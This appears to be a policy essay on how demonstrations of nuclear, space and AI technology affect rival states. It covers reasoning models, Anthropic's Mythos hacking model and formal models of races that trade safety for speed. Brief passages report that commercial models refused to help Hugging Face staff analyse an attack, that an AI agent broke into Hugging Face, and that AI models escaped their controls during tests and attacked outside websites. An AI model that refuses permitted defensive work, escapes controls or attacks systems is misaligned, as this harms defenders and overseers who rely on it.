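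The atomic bomb would not fit in either row of the table, because one side could follow its rival's progress and the other mostly could not. Moscow knew a great deal about Los Alamos in 1945, while Washington knew so little about the Soviet project that in 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Such an imbalance may be common when one side has better spies.

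### What the demonstrations changed

The time a rival took to respond is a rough guide to how far its own programme had already advanced. Pakistan took 17 days after India's 1998 nuclear tests, the United States took less than four months after Sputnik, and the Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima. Pakistan and the United States had the technology almost ready, so the demonstration mainly gave their governments a reason to use it. The Soviet Union still had to build an entire industry, and the largest effect of Hiroshima was probably that the government released the money and labour to do so.

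None of these demonstrations started the main rival's programme. Sweden is a better example of a state that started a programme because of a demonstration, though it never built a bomb. A major programme can also start without a demonstration. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb that nobody had shown to exist.

These cases cannot show how often demonstrations discourage rivals. Historians remember Hiroshima and Sputnik partly because rivals responded so strongly. A government that quietly ended its own program after seeing a rival succeed would have left much less evidence.

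These cases suggest that some secrets last longer than others. The Soviet Union learned of British work on the bomb within months of the secret committee's report, and the United States detected the first Soviet test within days. India hid the date of a test, but it had to keep that secret for only a few weeks. The principle behind the hydrogen bomb stayed secret even though Soviet intelligence had part of it, because Soviet scientists did not see its use until six years later.

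By 1945 the United States had failed to hide its bomb project from the Soviet Union. If it had neither tested nor used the bomb, it might still have delayed Stalin's decree, because he would have had only his spies' reports that the weapon would work. But it would have had to give up using the bomb against Japan, and its scientists could not have been certain that the plutonium design would explode.

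## What demonstrations of AI have done to rivals

An AI developer can demonstrate a model by releasing it, or by announcing what it did and keeping it private. A release also helps rivals build a similar model, because they can use the released one and perhaps copy it.

How much a release helps rivals depends on its form. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, rivals can study the model's answers. If it makes the model open-weight by publishing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download the model, modify it and run it unsupervised, and the company can't take it back.

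### Reasoning models in 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published graphs showing that o1 did better the longer it reasoned, but hid the raw reasoning from users and said little about the training. Other developers learned that the approach worked but had to find the method themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model two months later and released the finished version, R1, in January 2025, along with its weights and a paper on its training.

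DeepSeek's paper credited o1 with being the first model to improve reasoning by making it longer. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Both could be right, but o1 did not start DeepSeek's work. Seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1.

R1's effect on OpenAI is easier to see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and said the company would bring forward some of its releases. Such direct evidence of a rival's reaction is rare, though Altman also had customers and investors to reassure.

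*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) observes that R1 also put capable reasoning models outside the control of any single American laboratory, which shortened any advantage a laboratory could gain by withholding its own.

American opinion took longer to recover. Chinese models have trailed American ones by months on most evaluations, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that many people in Washington still feel the "DeepSeek shock" and suspect that the tests miss some hidden Chinese advantage. Like Sputnik, R1 seems to have affected the other side's sense of threat more than its knowledge of what was possible.

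### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with hacking abilities that it considered too dangerous for public release. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 partners access so that they could fix their software before others had similar models, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. OpenAI and Chinese companies were not among the partners, so for them the announcement was much like a foreign weapons test.

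Hackers need to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers were most concerned that Mythos could do both and combine several exploits into a complete attack.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Mythos is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, on an index built mostly from tests of exploit writing. The evidence that Mythos is also ahead at finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with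 the same funding. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Rivals' existing models may already have been able to do part of what Anthropic demonstrated, if someone paid to run them on enough code. A rival can act on that news within days by buying computing time, whereas matching a new capability would require training a new model.

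OpenAI appeared to catch up within weeks. Before the end of April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two. No model before Mythos had completed it. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos, 71.4% to 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

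Epoch AI thinks comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos overstated how close the two models were. Some used an early internal version of Mythos, much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, and both models scored near the maximum on several tests. AISI later found that the stronger version completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of trend, compared with seven for Mythos.

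Anthropic's announcement can't have led OpenAI to develop GPT-5.5, because three weeks is far too short to build such a model. The Council on Foreign Relations mentioned reports in April that OpenAI was about six months from a comparable model, so OpenAI was already working on one.

Chinese developers were further behind. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, complained that Chinese security companies would have to develop the technology themselves while Glasswing's partners improved their defences. A Chinese outlet for company founders warned that laboratories without access to the best models would find it increasingly hard even to learn how those models worked. But nobody important seems to have given up. Li (2026), at a Beijing research institute, wrote in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that Mythos made independent Chinese capability more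 urgent. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, promised a Chinese model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws, while Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The CyberGym scores are weak evidence of the models' relative ability, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached that test's ceiling.

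Outside tests gave mixed results. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment.

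### How the two governments responded

The American and Chinese governments both responded mainly by restricting access. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, fear of Mythos led the White House to adopt a system in which American companies in effect need approval before they release their most advanced models. In June the United States cut off foreign access to Mythos. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials privately feared the model as an offensive weapon and were drafting sanctions in case Washington acted first. Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

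China also began to hold back its own models. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October the Commerce Ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. By November Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive abilities of their new models, and Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without its weights. Ding and Anderson link these steps to the government's proposal in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

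The contest models do not include this response, in which a laggard keeps racing but stops sharing what it makes. Mythos was probably not the only cause. Researchers had reported that hackers were using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and over the summer American models had escaped their controls during tests and attacked outside websites. Chinese officials also had reason to treat strong hacking models as strategic assets once their own companies could build them.

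None of this shows whether China spent more on offensive uses of AI after April. If it did, it would have had strong reasons to hide the increase.

### How quickly followers catch up

Several organisations measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so these figures also give a rough idea of the gap between China and the United States. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general index, and an earlier Epoch estimate was three months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. For hacking, the fullest comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026.

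| Evaluator | Trailing model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |

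AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so their lag in hacking had since shrunk. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These figures compare release dates, so they leave out any deployment lag. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before release and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, a measured gap of four months is really seven. The gap also differs by task, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

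Epoch's trend can be used to check whether the announcement of Mythos sped up its followers. If Mythos was seven months ahead of trend in April 2026, an ordinary leading model would have reached its level around November, and a follower four to seven months behind would have done so between March and June 2027. A Chinese model that truly equalled Mythos in August 2026 would therefore have arrived at least seven months early. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos in Anthropic's test but was well behind on ExploitBench, so it is unclear whether there is any speed-up to explain. Uncertainty about the trend could also account for much of the difference between the expected and actual dates.

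Even a clear acceleration could have several causes. According to The Decoder, AISI regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Anthropic said that it had not deliberately trained some of the abilities Mythos showed. A company that improves its model's programming to win customers will also improve the model's hacking ability, whether or not it is responding to Mythos. It may also have bought more chips or trained on a rival's outputs. A record of a company moving money or staff after the announcement would be better evidence of a response, like Stalin's decree after Hiroshima. Tang's promise is the closest public evidence, but it does not show that Z.ai changed its plans.

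### Whom withholding delays

If followers catch up anyway, a developer that announces a model and withholds it gains only time. Commey examines whom this delays. In his model, a developer has a finished AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence agency, and ordinary defenders, such as a hospital, each look for a substitute. Both might build one, wait for a foreign release or buy access through an intermediary. Adversaries might also steal one.

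Suppose adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model at an arrival rate $\lambda_S$ and defenders at $\lambda_D$. The chance that a group still has no substitute after time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the model is equally useful to both groups, this is also how much a release would have added for each by then. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At these rates, withholding the model for a year would leave a larger share of defenders (50%) than adversaries (39%) without a substitute.

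That alone does not justify releasing a model. The main argument for withholding it concerns a third group, opportunistic attackers with little money or skill. They would hardly ever find a substitute, so they gain almost the full benefit of a public model.

Project Glasswing resembles a policy that Commey calls a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get the model for a period $\tau$ before everyone else. It works only if they install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. If they do so at rate $\mu$, the probability of success is

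$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

Commey sets $\mu$ at 2.5 a year, which means defenders need about five months on average. A four-month window then succeeds about half the time, and even an unlimited one succeeds only 72% of the time. Z.ai's two-week delay would succeed about 9% of the time. If adversaries needed only four months on average to find a substitute, no window could succeed more than 45% of the time. Four months is close to the measured lag of open-weight models, but Commey warns against equating that lag with the time adversaries need to find a substitute, because an adversary may be unable to run a model on the day it appears, or may have stolen an equivalent earlier.

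The formula also helps to judge Anthropic's decision to publicise what it withheld. Commey shows that an adversary which values a capability more will work harder to get it, though he then holds the rates fixed. Suppose announcing a model raises the adversaries' rate, $\lambda_S$, from 0.95 to 1.5. The chance of success with an unlimited window falls from 72% to about 63%. But the announcement may also persuade defenders to hurry, and if their rate, $\mu$, rises from 2.5 to 4, the chance rises to about 73%. With a long window only the ratio of the two rates matters, so publicity helps if it speeds defenders up by a larger proportion than adversaries. A Chinese technology outlet defended Anthropic on similar grounds, arguing that companies would not repair their software unless someone disclosed the threat.

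Commey's full comparison also counts commercial benefits, misuse and the impossibility of recalling published weights. He ran it with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with removable safeguards was best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. When he widened the range of assumptions, permanent control rose to 32% and open release with removable safeguards fell to 33%. The shares depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

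One incident suggests that refusals by AI models hinder defenders in practice. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models, and nobody has counted how often such refusals happen.

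### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has been the most visible demonstration of military AI. Russia's Lancet drones carry a small computer that recognises targets in the last phase of an attack, and a Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that combat results persuade other states more quickly than tests on a range, and that armed forces elsewhere responded by moving money into autonomous weapons and defences against drones.

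They cite no particular budget, and they concede that much of the investment may owe little to any demonstration. The American Replicator programme shows how hard it is to tell. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023, 18 months into the war in Ukraine, to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Her main reason was China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The war made it easier to believe that cheap drones could offset such an advantage, but the United States had faced that disadvantage before the war and had been developing autonomous weapons for years.

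Other states may also have learned more from the war in Ukraine about cheap drones than about AI. According to Kempkey and colleagues, neither side has fielded fully autonomous swarms, and people still fly most of the drones. A government that buys small drones because of the war is mostly joining a build-up of a known weapon. It is still unclear whether autonomous swarms are feasible, though the war has so far provided some hints.

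Observers can learn from videos that a drone destroyed a tank, but allies of the country that used it also learn how to build the drone and keep it working when the enemy jams its signals. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, Russia sends Iran's designs back with improvements based on what it learns in combat, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory.

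Commey notes that the first advantage from drones soon faded once both sides had them, and that cheap attacks then forced expensive defences. He is wary of comparing drones to AI models, because anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, while drones need factories, operators and spare parts.

### What an AI developer can hide

Nuclear tests leave traces, but an AI model can do useful work for months without anyone outside the company noticing. Anthropic had a working early version of Mythos before April, and its rivals could not have measured it. Outsiders who want to verify restraint face the same difficulty.

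The owner of an internal model can also choose what to reveal about it. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from a model it had not released. Experts can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, so a correct proof of an open problem is much better evidence of the model's ability than a company's own test scores. But it does not reveal the training method, the cost, or how many problems the model failed to solve. Such results can encourage rivals without giving them much help.

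Data centres are harder to conceal. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them, though the photographs don't show which chips are inside or how busy they are. ChinaTalk points out that nobody outside has a confident estimate of China's total computing power, and argues that a government could hide a secret model fairly easily among the many that companies are already training. Chip purchases reveal more, unless the chips are smuggled or made in China. Since January 2026 the United States has considered sales of certain advanced chips to China case by case, so a Chinese company that wants to buy them legally has to let the American government know.

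The researchers may be the hardest part of a secret AI project to hide. China has few leading AI researchers, many of them have worked abroad, and they know one another. If several stopped publishing and left their companies, colleagues would notice, as Flerov did when American physicists stopped publishing. One ChinaTalk writer therefore expects that if the Chinese government wanted a secret model, it would take over part of an existing laboratory. She estimated a 45% chance that Beijing would keep its first Mythos-level model inside laboratories and ministries, while three colleagues gave estimates between 10% and 20%.

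Methods leak when staff take their knowledge to new jobs, and thieves may copy a model's weights. Companies also leak methods by mistake, as Anthropic did in March 2026 when it published more than 500,000 lines of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. A rival can learn from a model without breaking in, by training another model to imitate its answers. Developers call this distillation. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accused Alibaba's Qwen team of distilling Claude.

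Distillation gives AI developers a reason for secrecy that bomb makers did not have, because every customer who can question a model can collect its answers to train a copy. Restricting Mythos to about 50 partners made that much harder, but it also meant giving up most potential sales, which a company can't do for long if it has to fund its next model from the earnings of the last one. A state that funds its own models doesn't need those sales and could keep a model hidden until it chose to use it.

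## Whether knowing a rival's position makes racers neglect safety

A demonstration can make a race more dangerous even if it doesn't draw in new rivals or make anyone work faster. States already racing may learn from it how close they are to their rivals, and respond by moving effort from safety to performance.

### A race that the better performer always wins

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but they thought the model could also apply to other technology races.

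Each racer starts with a capability $x$ between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. (Here $\mu$ is the highest possible capability, whereas in the contest models it was the rate at which a racer finished its product.) The racer then chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Its performance is $x - s$, and the racer with the best performance wins. The winner's technology works with probability $s$, and otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

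A racer values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is enmity. The examples below use two states. Enmity is 0.9 unless stated otherwise, so each state values its rival's safe victory at 0.1.

A state can add at most 1 to its performance by abandoning safety. If $\mu$ is 10, most differences in capability are larger than that, so reducing precautions rarely changes who wins. If $\mu$ is 0.5, a laggard can overtake a fully cautious leader by giving up half its precautions.

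Suppose information is public and the leader's capability is 0.09 higher than the laggard's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.41. Winning that way would be worth about 0.41 to the laggard, compared with 0.05 for losing. The leader therefore has to cut safety until the laggard no longer gains by overtaking it. This happens at 0.1, where the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.01 to win, and winning and losing would each be worth 0.01 to it.

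In general, the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/\eta$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is the capability gap. If $\eta = 0.9$, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 when the gap is 0.45 and takes full precautions when the gap is 0.9 or more.

If information is private, a state must base its safety level on its own capability alone. It chooses $x/(1+\eta)$, again up to a maximum of 1. A state with a capability of 0.95 chooses 0.5, while one with 1.9 or more takes full precautions because it is likely to win anyway. The more capable state always wins in this version of the model, so the winner has skipped some precautions only if both states were weak.

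With $\mu = 3$ and private information, both states are weak enough for the winner to cut corners in 40% of races, and its average safety level in those races is 0.67. Under public information, the states are close enough for the leader to cut corners in 51% of races, and its average safety level in those is 0.47. The overall risk of disaster is about 13% under private information and 27% under public information.

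With $\mu = 1$, the two risks are almost the same, at 65% under private information and 63% under public information. Under private information, a state would need a capability of 1.9 to take full precautions. No state has that much, and even the strongest chooses a safety level of only 0.53. Under public information, the leader can see when its rival is far behind, which lets it choose a safety level above 0.53 in 28% of races.

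When $\mu$ is at least $1+\eta$, the risks are

$$D_{\text{private}}=\frac{(1+\eta)^2}{3\mu^2},\qquad D_{\text{public}}=\frac{\eta}{\mu}-\frac{\eta^2}{3\mu^2}.$$

Doubling $\mu$ cuts the risk to a quarter under private information, but only to about half under public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that under private information, the winner is dangerous only if every racer is weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as $\mu$ rises. Under public information, the two best racers need only be close.

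They also consider racers that do not know even their own capability. The table compares all three cases for two states.

| $\mu$ | No capability known | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

States that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same safety level. Each is equally likely to be the leader, so none has the reason to gamble that a state would have if it knew it was weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this ignorance is never riskier than private information, even if luck affects who wins.

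Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this level of ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it unrealistic for states, which usually have some idea of how to build the technology. Where such ignorance does exist, a demonstration could end it by showing a state which approach works, so that the state can judge how well its laboratories and factories suit that approach. With $\mu = 1.44$, the risk would rise from 20% to 49% if states learned their own capability this way, even without learning anything about each other's position.

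At the highest enmity, public information is never safer than private information. But if enmity falls to 0.5 and $\mu$ is 1, the risk is 42% under public information and 56% under private information. A laggard that minds losing less gives up when it is less far behind, so public information lets more leaders be more careful.

Additional racers usually increase the risk. With $\mu = 3$, going from two racers to five raises it from 13% to 46% under private information and from 27% to 51% under public information. The exception is a race with private information in which capability matters a great deal. With $\mu = 10$, five racers are slightly safer than two, because it is more likely that at least one of them is strong enough to win without neglecting safety.

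### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the slightest advantage in performance guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of their model for two states but let the weaker performer win sometimes. State $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{m(x_i-s_i)}}{e^{m(x_i-s_i)}+e^{m(x_j-s_j)}},$$

where $m$ is decisiveness. At $m = 0$ each state has an even chance whatever it does, and as $m$ grows without limit the better performer wins for certain.

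The effect is easiest to see with two equally capable states under public information. If one of them gives up a little safety, it gains a better chance of winning, but its victory is worth less. These effects balance when both choose a safety level of

$$s=\frac{2}{m\eta},$$

up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, equal rivals take full precautions as long as decisiveness is below about 2.2. They choose 0.44 when it is 5 and 0.22 when it is 10.

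For unequal rivals one has to solve the two states' choices together. Doing so gives the following risks of disaster under public information.

| Capability gap | $m=5$ | $m=10$ | Better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 18% | 0% |

Luck makes a close race much safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, but it makes a very unequal race somewhat more dangerous, because a reckless laggard may win. For example, with a gap of 0.9 and decisiveness of 5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.99 and the laggard chooses 0.35, yet the laggard wins about one time in five.

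Public information has two opposing effects on safety. States that learn they are far apart take more precautions, while those that learn they are close cut safety to win. Lower decisiveness reduces the temptation to cut safety most for close rivals. When information is private, states do not know whether they are close, so they add precautions more slowly as decisiveness falls.

Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated whether public or private information is riskier for $\mu = 1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9. Public information is riskier when decisiveness is above about 6, and private information is riskier below that, except when decisiveness is very low and states take full precautions in either case.

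At these same settings, however, the risks under public information and secrecy both approach about 49% as decisiveness grows without limit, so the extra danger from public information eventually disappears. With $\mu = 1$, public information is slightly safer than secrecy when the better performer always wins. It is clearly more dangerous than secrecy only if decisiveness is high and capabilities also vary widely.

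Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise during a race. Early on, nobody knows which approach will work, so extra effort may achieve nothing. Near the end, states know what remains to be done, and a small advantage may settle the outcome. They conclude that states should know each other's capabilities early in a race but not late.

A leader has nearly the opposite incentive. The contest models imply that it should hide its early successes and show its later ones, which would reveal its position when doing so is most likely to start a scramble between close rivals. But an early demonstration can also bring new states into the race, which the argument for early openness leaves out.

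The evidence that decisiveness makes states neglect safety comes mainly from the atomic bomb. By 1942, physicists had narrowed their estimates of the uranium needed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States then sharply raised spending on the bomb and later held the first test despite Teller's fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

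Other explanations are at least as plausible. The United States had entered the war in December 1941, which was reason enough to hurry. Before the test, its physicists had also calculated that ignition was very unlikely, so the decision to go ahead is weak evidence that the government gave up safety for speed.

### When the loser can cause a disaster too

So far only the winner's safety has mattered, but a state that loses a race for a biological weapon may already have let a pathogen escape. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also consider races in which overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, with weight $\gamma$ on the winner's.

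This makes states less careful. A state's precautions still slow only its own work, but they now do less to make its own victory safe. Some of their benefit goes to making a rival's victory safer, which a hostile state hardly values.

The increase in risk can be large. If two states know nothing about capabilities, $\mu = 1.44$, and the better performer always wins, the risk is 20% when only the winner's safety matters and 56% when both states' safety matters equally. Simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues show the same tendency under public information.

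A demonstration is often itself a dangerous test. If both states run tests to deter each other, each adds to the risk whether or not it wins the race.

### What the model takes as given

The model assumes that two states are already racing, so it cannot show whether a demonstration brings a state into the race or drives one out. It also fixes what each state knows, so neither can choose to publish or spy. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their four historical illustrations do not remove the limits, because they also treat the information each state had as given.

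A simple extension suggests how much this omission matters. A state without a rival has no reason to neglect safety, so in the model its risk of causing a disaster is zero. Suppose country A is far enough along to demonstrate its technology, and the better performer always wins. If a demonstration brings country B into the race and makes capabilities public, the risk rises to 27% with $\mu = 3$ and to 63% with $\mu = 1$.

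Suppose that B might be racing anyway. With $\mu = 1$, openness is slightly safer than secrecy, with a risk of 63% rather than 65%. But if secrecy keeps B out of the race even one time in thirty, secrecy is safer. The effect on whether B enters can easily outweigh the effect on safety that the model was built to study.

With $\mu = 3$, a demonstration would be as safe as secrecy only if it persuaded more than half of rivals, chosen at random, to quit. In practice, the rivals most likely to quit are far behind, and they don't cause the leader to neglect safety. If every rival with a gap of 0.9 or more gave up, 49% of rivals would leave, but the overall risk would stay at 27% because the leader was already taking full precautions against them. Their leaving would reduce the risk only if luck gave them some chance of winning.

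States also have their own reasons to choose secrecy or openness. With $\mu = 3$, consider a state with a capability of 2.5, stronger than five rivals in six. Before it knows which rival it faces, its expected payoff is 0.85 if information is private and 0.69 if it is public, because openness would force it to cut corners whenever its rival turned out to be close in capability. In this example, the strong state's preference for secrecy is also good for safety.

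A real demonstration seldom makes information public in the model's sense. When state A shows a working weapon while its rival B works in secret, B learns something about A, but A may learn nothing about B. A then cannot tell whether to relax or hurry, and may fear that B is close. Neither model includes such one-sided knowledge.

Another problem is the assumption that budgets are fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend it by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to expand their military spending greatly. Yet Soviet spending on the bomb rose sharply after Hiroshima, as did American spending on space after Sputnik. A government that responds to a demonstration by spending more may be able to catch up without cutting safety. But if the extra money brings a distant laggard close to the leader, both states may take more risks.

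The model also assumes that both states know how decisive the race is. If two equally capable states believe decisiveness is 10 when it is really 2, they choose a safety level of 0.22 and run a 78% risk of disaster. Both would have taken full precautions had they known the true value. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn against exaggerated claims of fast and certain progress. A demonstration can have the same effect if it convinces states that the path to the technology is now clear.

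These percentages depend on how the model measures capability and safety, and they do not predict the danger of any real race. Nobody has measured $\mu$ or decisiveness for a weapons programme. Newer work relaxes some of the model's assumptions. For example, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible to rivals only after a deployment lag.

### A laggard that can wait

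In the models above, each state makes a single choice, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* lets states wait until they understand a technology better. It has three levels of knowledge, and in each period a state below the top level has some chance of moving up. Each state can see its own level and its rival's. A state may use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state at the top level can use the technology with no risk of disaster.

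Suppose that the leader is at the second level and the laggard at the first. The laggard's only version of the technology is one that it barely understands. To see when it will gamble, assume for simplicity that it will lose for certain if it waits. Let $h$ be the chance that its attempt ends the race, either in victory or in disaster, and let $d$ be the chance that it ends in disaster. Compared with losing, victory is worth $\eta$ more to the laggard and a disaster $1-\eta$ less. It should gamble if

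$$\eta h > d.$$

With $d = 0.11$ and $h = 0.3$, the laggard waits at an enmity of 0.3 and gambles at 0.6. If it is so far behind that $h$ is only 0.15, it waits even at an enmity of 0.6. The most dangerous laggard is therefore both hostile and fairly capable.

The full model also allows for the leader's own attempts and for later progress, but its main result depends on the same product of enmity and the laggard's chance of ending the race. If the product is low, neither state takes a risk before it has mastered the technology. If it is moderate, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. If it is high, the laggard gambles, and catching up makes the race safer. This result holds for particular ranges of risk and speed of progress, though numerical calculations suggest the overall pattern is more general.

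In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a close race can be safer, while Emery-Xu and colleagues find that close rivals are the most dangerous. These results seem to contradict each other, but the models make different assumptions about what a laggard gains by catching up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard learns to use its weaker technology more safely. In one of the paper's examples, this lowers the chance that using the technology causes a disaster from 11% to 1%. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that becomes more capable gains performance but doesn't learn to use its existing technology more safely.

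Whether a demonstration makes a laggard more careful may therefore depend on what it reveals. If a hostile laggard is about to gamble, information about methods that helps it catch up could make the race safer. But if the laggard is so far behind that it would have waited, the same information could make it capable enough to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that greater openness could have either effect, and that a state that expects to soon lose its secrets has a reason to take more risks while it is still ahead.

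Sharing safety research can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version of the technology if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20%, the leader also holds back while it is ahead. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could lead both states to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, which may use the riskiest version anyway and so benefit from any improvement in its safety.

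When the model allows several outcomes, these results describe the safest one. Real states might fail to coordinate on it, so the model may understate the danger. The model also assumes that a shared disaster is worse for each state than losing the race. A government that thought defeat was as bad as a disaster would be even more willing to take risks.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fear of falling behind could also affect officials' judgment directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that this fear might lead them to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system. Experiments can test only to a limited extent whether people react this way.

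Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

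A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback.

The experiment did not confirm its preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. Players in a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

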